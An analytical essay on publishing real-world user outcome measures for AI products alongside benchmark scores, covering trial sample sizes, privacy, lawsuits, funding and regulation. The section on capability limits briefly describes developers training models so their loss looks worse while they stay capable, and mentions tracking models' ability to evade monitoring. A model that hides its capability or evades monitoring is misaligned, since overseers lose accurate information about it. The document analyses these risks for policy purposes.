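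Since 2021, EU CO2 rules have required new cars to carry meters that record their fuel use and manufacturers to report the data, according to the European Environment Agency. In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) used these records for about 8 million cars and found that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted 18% more CO2 than their official values, and those registered in 2023 emitted 19% more. Fuel logs that drivers kept voluntarily showed a gap of only 11% to 12%, so even a simple quantity like fuel use can depend on whose records researchers use.

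Plug-in hybrids were far worse, with those registered in 2023 emitting about five times their official values. This is mainly because the official calculation assumes that people drive on electricity much more than they do. Testing an AI with questions that include every relevant fact involves a similar assumption, that users will supply those facts. newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports that the gap between official and real emissions amounts to about 20 million tonnes of uncounted CO2 for each year's new plug-in hybrids.

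Nitrogen oxide emissions fell sharply once cars had to pass a road test. But the gap between laboratory and road CO2 emissions kept growing while regulators collected road data and still judged carmakers by laboratory values. The comparison isn't perfect, because better exhaust treatment can remove nitrogen oxides but not CO2, but it suggests that publishing outcomes may achieve little if rewards still depend on the test. The EU plans to correct its assumption about how much plug-in hybrids drive on electricity in 2027, but carmakers want the correction cancelled, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*.

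AI developers' logs could serve some of the same purposes as fuel meters, but developers are largely free to choose what they publish about user outcomes. A meter also measures litres directly, while a figure for hours saved depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. Regulators can use even old fuel records to correct the test for new cars, and records of how people used older AI models could similarly help correct AI benchmarks.

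## Whether developers should publish outcome measures alongside scores

AI developers have no general duty to report how their users fare, whereas carmakers in the EU have to report how much fuel their new cars use on the road. Some researchers think developers should report user outcomes anyway. Objections include the cost of the necessary studies and the risk of lawsuits.

### The case for publishing

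*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) makes the fullest case for publishing outcome measures. It proposes that companies selling coding assistants publish separate results for junior, mid-level and senior programmers, and that companies selling AI to schools report whether students can still do the work by themselves some weeks later. A school choosing between two AI mathematics tutors could then compare how much its pupils are likely to learn from each, whereas a mathematics benchmark mainly shows how well each tutor can do mathematics.

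Publication could also change what developers work on. As of May 2025, no major benchmark tested data organisation, such as reformatting a list of citations, although it was one of the most common uses of AI. According to the University of Sydney, companies were neglecting such tasks in favour of ones that are easy to test. If a developer published figures showing that half of its users had to redo their citations by hand, it would have a reason to fix the problem, and buyers would notice when it did.

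Publishing outcome figures regularly might also reveal harm sooner. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a system from the hospital-software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal tests, and hospitals had adopted it widely. In 2021 outside researchers reported that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18% of patients. Hospitals might have learned this earlier if Epic had been required to publish results from its first customers.

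Mondal and Bhardwaj base their argument on 28 such cases (25 in another passage of the paper). They looked for systems with good scores and bad results, so the cases can't show how often the two occur together. Several are old or don't involve generative AI. Epic's system, for example, calculated a risk score from patients' records. The cases are better evidence of how things go wrong than of how today's chatbots perform.

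In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar argue that companies' AI pilots stall because the products behave unpredictably in real work, and that testing each product on the jobs its users do would lead more companies to adopt AI. Both run organisations that carry out such tests, so they would gain if companies took the advice. Some of their examples are also out of date, such as GPT-5's failure to draw an accurate map of the United States. A developer could do everything they recommend without publishing any of the results, which would improve its product but wouldn't help buyers compare it with others.

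### A four-stage evaluation

Mondal and Bhardwaj define the utility of an AI product as a change in what a person can do:

utility = capability after using the AI − capability before.

"Capability" here means what the person can do, measured in several ways, such as speed, accuracy and skill without help. An invented coding assistant, DevAssist, illustrates the method. A company is considering giving it to 5,000 engineers, and its vendor advertises an 89% score on a coding test and 32% faster task completion.

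| Stage | What the evaluators do | DevAssist |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People and goals | List who is affected and what each group wants | Senior, junior and security engineers, managers, and the software's end users |
| 2. Measures | Decide what would count as an improvement and how to measure it | Speed, skill, security, teamwork and end users' trust |
| 3. Mechanisms | Predict how the product could help or harm people over time | Juniors may lose skills they stop practising |
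| 4. Measurement | Compare people alone, AI alone and both together, repeat later, and report each group separately | +0.4 for seniors, −0.3 for juniors, −0.5 for security review |

If the company had 3,000 senior and 2,000 junior engineers, the average effect would be +0.12. A manager who saw only the average would buy DevAssist for everyone, although it makes the juniors worse at their jobs.

The subtraction in the formula can easily mislead. Suppose junior engineers score 50 on a skills test, and a year later would score 60 without AI but only 56 with it. If we compare them only with their own earlier scores, DevAssist appears to have raised their scores by 6 points, when they are 4 points lower than they would have been without it. The comparison in the fourth stage would show the loss, but only if some juniors went without AI for the whole year, and METR's experience with programmers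 suggests that few would agree to that.

Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that all this is expensive and propose ways to reduce the cost. Before launch, evaluators would register what they will measure, for whom and when, so that nobody can switch to a more flattering measure later. Simulated users, such as an AI model playing a junior programmer with a deadline, would estimate long-term effects in days. Cheap tests on cases typical of one kind of user would guide everyday development. Both would first have to match results from real users. Mondal and Bhardwaj take particularly seriously the objection that a simulated user may share the blind spots of the AI it is testing, and they rule out using simulations to certify a product.

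The paper applies the method only to DevAssist and, in hindsight, to Epic's sepsis system. Nobody yet knows what the full procedure would cost for a real chatbot with millions of users, or whether it would finish before the developer replaced the model.

### Different users, different results

The same model can produce good results for one customer and bad results for another. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that outcomes depend on the user, the context and how the conversation goes, so they are hard to benchmark. A developer could fairly complain that a low outcome figure reflects its customers' inexperience or another company's badly designed app.

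Customers buy a product, not a bare model, so they need a figure that includes the effect of the app. Differences between users are a bigger problem, as an invented example shows.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Success among experts | 90% | 92% |
| Success among beginners | 60% | 65% |
| Share of users who are experts | 80% | 40% |
| Average over the product's own users | 84% | 76% |
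| Average if half the users were experts | 75% | 79% |

Product B is better for both groups, but a buyer who saw only the averages would choose A. Developers can prevent this mistake by reporting each group separately or by recalculating both averages for the same mix of users. Both methods require developers to agree on the groups and to know which one each user belongs to. Separate reporting would also let beginners look up the results for their own group, which would be more useful to them than any overall ranking.

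Developers would also be tempted to study only their happiest customers, as companies usually do when they publish customer stories. An outside body could prevent this by sampling randomly from everyone who opened the product for a given purpose. This would also avoid the kind of selection that distorted the surgical report cards.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose 80% of users succeed with one product and 82% with another. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of users they need for each product is then

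n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The success rates are p₁ and p₂, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates. With success rates of 0.80 and 0.82, the term in square brackets is 0.3076 and the denominator is 0.0004, so n is about 6,000. The difference between the success rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of users needed.

| Success with the second product | Users needed for each product |
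|---|---|
| 81% | 24,600 |
| 82% | 6,000 |
| 85% | 900 |
| 90% | 200 |

These numbers are correct only if each person's result is independent of everyone else's. Staff at the same firm share training, managers and software, so their results tend to be similar. If researchers assigned each firm to one product, with 50 users per firm and a modest correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' results, they would need about 3.5 times as many people, or roughly 21,000 for each product.

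A benchmark run takes hours and needs no participants, but Chang and colleagues had to collect 7,336 conversations to test two models on 396 questions, about nine per question for each model. Reiter (2025) complains in *benchmarks distract us from what matters* that even when choosing between benchmarks, researchers often picked a simpler coding test over SWE-bench because SWE-bench was complicated and expensive to run. If researchers avoid the more expensive benchmark, few developers are likely to volunteer to run a trial with 12,000 people.

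Small differences are hard to detect on benchmarks as well. Suppose two models answer the same questions, and on 10% of them one model is right and the other is wrong. A tester then needs about 2,000 questions to distinguish a score of 80% from one of 82% with the usual error rates. SWE-bench Verified had only 500. Adding questions is still much cheaper than recruiting users. Two models can also attempt the same question, whereas a person who has solved a problem can't attempt it afresh with a second product.

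The cost also depends on what buyers want to know. A law firm may not care about a two-point difference in success rates if one product is cheaper or easier to use. Data from 200 users of each product would probably be enough to detect a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. A developer that only wants to publish its own success rate would need about 1,500 users for a margin of error of two points either way.

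A large developer can easily find these users, since 12,000 people are about 0.0015% of the 800 million who were using ChatGPT each week in late 2025, but checking what happened to them is expensive. An AI judge could do some of the checking, but judges are biased, and researchers need some human verdicts to correct them. Hardt reports that when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction can at most halve the number of human verdicts needed. In that case, a study that would otherwise need experts to check 12,000 results would still need them to check at least about 6,000.

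Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that the cost of evaluation should be compared with the cost of the harm it prevents, which may be far greater. This is a good argument for society to pay for such studies, but it is less persuasive as a reason for a developer to pay, because patients or students would get most of the benefit.

### Trials that keep up with releases

A developer may replace a model before a trial of it finishes. Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting a standing panel instead of new participants for each trial. With 24,000 people who each do one task a month, they could compare four products every month at 6,000 users each, and replace an old model as soon as a new one came out. The method suits short tasks such as checking a bill. It wouldn't show whether a student taught by a model in autumn still remembers algebra in the spring, because that model would no longer be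 on sale.

Some people would leave such effects to monitoring after release, much as doctors report the side effects of drugs. Mondal and Bhardwaj agree that monitoring is essential but point out that it detects harm only after people have suffered it. It also may not show whether the model, the user or the workplace caused the harm. A developer could limit the number of people harmed by releasing a product to a small random group and waiting some weeks before offering it to everyone else, but it would lose some sales in the meantime, and a rival might launch first.

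### Privacy, gaming and what counts as good

A published success rate doesn't identify any user if the groups are large enough, but collecting the data behind it can threaten privacy. To learn whether a tenant got a deposit back, a developer would have to contact the tenant later or obtain records from somebody else. It could include only people who agree to take part, but if 10% agree, it would have to invite 120,000 people to get 12,000. Those who agree may also differ from the rest. People who had an embarrassing or painful experience may be the least likely to reply, in which case the figures would miss some of the harms that matter most.

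Developers could also raise an outcome figure without helping anyone, for instance by asking users how things went at the moment they are most pleased. Registering the method in advance, as Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest, prevents some such tricks, and counting refusals as failures removes the reward for declining difficult questions. Outcome measures can still be harder to inflate than benchmark scores. Memorising test answers raises a score without benefiting anyone, but it is difficult to increase the number of tenants who recover their deposits without helping some tenants. This advantage shrinks the further a measure is from a real result, and disappears if the developer only asks users whether they are satisfied.

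Someone also has to decide what a good outcome is. A student may want to finish an essay quickly while the teacher wants the student to learn to write. A lonely person may enjoy talking to a chatbot every evening, and a psychologist may see the habit as dependence. Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that benchmark designers already make such choices without stating them, so stating the choice is less subjective. Stating a choice makes it easier to criticise, but a school still has to decide whether it prefers faster essays or better writers.

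*ImpactBench* notes that clinicians, teachers and legal scholars are often well placed to see how AI affects people but may lack the technical skills to write a benchmark, so the effects they notice can go unmeasured. It also argues that scoring single replies misses patterns such as repeated encouragement of dependence. Developers could avoid some disagreement by starting with outcomes that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether a refund arrived or a programmer had to undo a change.

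### The risk of lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policy. The company also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harm.

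Companies have a legal reason not to publish how many of their users come to harm. OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, for example, could help a plaintiff argue that the company knew about the danger. But withholding such figures offers only limited protection, because US courts can order companies to hand over internal records. Publishing bad results would also give a company a better defence against accusations that it overstated its product's safety, such as the one the states have made against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

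Lawsuits may discourage developers from measuring harms even more than from publishing the results, because a court can't demand records of a harm that the developer never measured. One solution comes from aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots report their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator normally doesn't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. Lawmakers could similarly stop plaintiffs from using a developer's published outcome figures against it. Injured users would then find it harder to prove their cases, so this protection would make most sense for figures that nobody would otherwise collect.

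### What capability scores do well

Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that defenders and critics of benchmarks are often talking about different uses of the same score. Researchers use a score as a compass, to see whether a change improved a model. A hospital or regulator may want a certificate, meaning evidence that a system is good enough to use, and a score that works well as a compass can be nearly useless for that purpose.

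Koyejo's main example is a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues wrote new questions for the image test ImageNet. Every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A researcher could still have used the old scores to choose a good model, but a company that relied on the old accuracy would have had many more errors than it expected. Koyejo adds that the ranking can also change, especially when some developers train for the test more than others.

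The people harmed by a misleading score also differ. A research team wastes some of its own time and money, but if a hospital buys a system because of the score, patients suffer, and they had no say in the choice of test. A company can try a product on a few staff before buying it for everyone, but regulators often can't run such trials, and companies will start to optimise for whatever test the rules specify. Regulators therefore need stronger evidence than most buyers do, though Koyejo thinks nobody yet knows how to build a general certificate for AI systems with many uses.

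*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends using benchmarks to find promising medical models, but not to justify using those models on patients. Many medical AI systems with high accuracy on past records have failed in practice, while some with modest scores have helped patients. A hospital that tried only the top three models on a leaderboard could therefore miss the one that would have helped most.

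Hardt also defends benchmarks by pointing to how they rank models. Researchers built a test called ImageNot from noisy web images, making it as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings, not scores.

Language models have made rankings less reliable, partly because developers prepare models differently for each test. Leaderboards also combine many tests into one ranking, which can make the order depend on models that nobody would choose. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tests, and a leaderboard ranks them by their average place. A's average is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Then two weak models join, which come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A's places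 are now 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B's average is still 1.67, so B leads although neither A nor B has changed.

Quanta Magazine summarises Hardt's view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He thinks researchers can repair some of the faults, for instance by giving all models the same practice before a test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes repairs modelled on university entrance exams. Developers would submit models to a sealed system that tests them on secret questions. After each round, the organisers would retire and publish some of the questions. Question writers would also have to publish a digital fingerprint of their questions and answers beforehand, so that outsiders could later check that nobody had changed them.

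A sealed exam, which Wohnig and colleagues call "certificate-grade", would make contamination and selective reporting much harder. But it would still test models on their own, so it would certify that the score was obtained honestly, not that the product is useful. Mondal and Bhardwaj argue against relying on better benchmarks alone, because a harder test given once can't show whether people lose skills over a year. They still value benchmarks for tracking progress and for low-stakes uses, and want outcome measures added to them.

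### Limits on what models can do

Capability measures are also useful because developers can take them before a model has users, when there are no outcomes to measure. If a model could be dangerous as soon as it exists, a safety rule has to apply before anyone uses it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would agree not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

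Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model gives each possible next token a probability. Researchers calculate

loss = −(sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to the actual tokens) / (number of tokens).

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki expects models to gain major new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and expects current methods of checking their behaviour to get worse. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

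Losses per token are hard to compare across developers because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two developers' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. A developer that splits the passage into 100 tokens would report a loss of 0.80 per token, while one that splits it into 115 would report 0.70, at the edge of Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to any limit. Dividing total loss by the number of characters in a shared set of texts would remove most of this problem.

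In a reply on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the proposal and published the company's own loss figures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the details. Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so it would have reached a limit first, even though it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

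Kaplan also warns that developers could easily avoid a limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit would reverse their usual incentive to make a model look better on a test than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

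Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Larsen and colleagues share some of these concerns but still support a limit. They expect that a competent auditor would notice blatant tricks and that developers could improve the rule over time.

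Outcome measures couldn't replace any of these, because a newly trained model doesn't have users yet. The exchange does show that a capability measure can become unreliable once a rule depends on it, even if it has worked well for researchers for years.

### Who would produce the figures

Developers, a jointly funded body, customers or the law could each bring outcome measures about.

| Method | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
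|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Each developer | Developers have the data and can start at once | They choose what to measure and publish |
| Independent trials from a common fund | Developers jointly | Every product faces the same method | A developer may refuse to join |
| Pooled records from buyers | Customers | The figures come from real work | Firms keep different records and guard them |
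| Legal duty | Developers, plus the state for enforcement | Nobody can opt out | Rules change slowly and companies may do the minimum |

The exchange on perplexity gives some hope for voluntary reporting. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI published them anyway, and Anthropic responded within weeks with its own, which resembles the start of unravelling. But both companies said they were worried about safety, and neither set of figures suggested that customers were getting a bad product. A company would find it much harder to publish a report that one user in five had failed.

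Independent trials would be more trustworthy if developers didn't choose the testers. Wohnig and colleagues mention the credit-rating agency Moody's as an example of the oversight that financial markets rely on. But Moody's is also an example of the risk, because companies pay it to rate their own debt. In 2017 it agreed to pay nearly $864 million to settle US claims over its ratings of mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Developers could instead pay a fixed share of revenue into a common fund, and a separate body would choose the products, tasks and researchers.

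Such a fund would need little money by the industry's standards. At $50 per participant, a comparison with 12,000 people would cost $600,000. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and 0.1% of that would pay for 28 such comparisons. The $50 is a guess for a short task that can be checked quickly. An hour of a doctor's time for each case would cost several times more.

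Customers could also pool their own test results. Suppose 40 law firms each test two products, using 150 contracts per product. A single firm could reliably detect a difference in accuracy only if it were about 11 percentage points or more, such as 80% versus 91%. Together the firms would have 6,000 contracts per product, enough to detect a two-point difference if every firm assigned contracts at random and counted errors in the same way. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose something similar, a repository that would make basic facts about each use of AI public but restrict access to the detailed results. Firms may hesitate to reveal their errors to competitors or clients, so a trade association would probably have to collect the records and remove the names.

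A common fund seems the best of these options for comparing products, because it applies one method to all of them and can afford large samples. Developers' own reports would be more useful for early warnings, since only developers can see problems on the first day of a release.

### What the law already requires

American advertising law restricts what AI companies can claim, but doesn't oblige them to measure anything. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The amount of evidence needed depends on factors including the claim, the harm if it is false and the cost of checking it. A company that says tests prove something must have such tests.

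In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised an accuracy of 98%, but the FTC said independent tests had found 53% on general text, little better than chance if half the texts are AI-written. The software had been developed for academic writing, but Workado sold it for much wider use. The settlement bars Workado from making claims about how well its products work unless it has reliable evidence at the time.

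Requiring developers to have evidence for the claims they advertise gives buyers some protection against invented outcome figures, which makes honest ones more believable. But developers need evidence about outcomes only if they make claims about them, so the cheapest way to comply is to advertise scores. Advertising a true score on a coding benchmark requires only a record of the test, while claiming that a product saves programmers five hours a week requires a study of programmers.

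The EU's AI Act comes closer to a duty to measure outcomes, but mainly for uses it classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or grading exams. Companies supplying these systems must state how accurate they are, keep collecting data on how they perform in use, and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to the authorities. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents under separate rules.

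These rules focus on accuracy and harm, so a company can comply without finding out whether its product saves anyone time. They don't class an ordinary office assistant as high-risk, and the public has no general right to see the monitoring data that companies collect. Lawmakers could give buyers much more information without requiring new studies by making companies publish a summary of that data.
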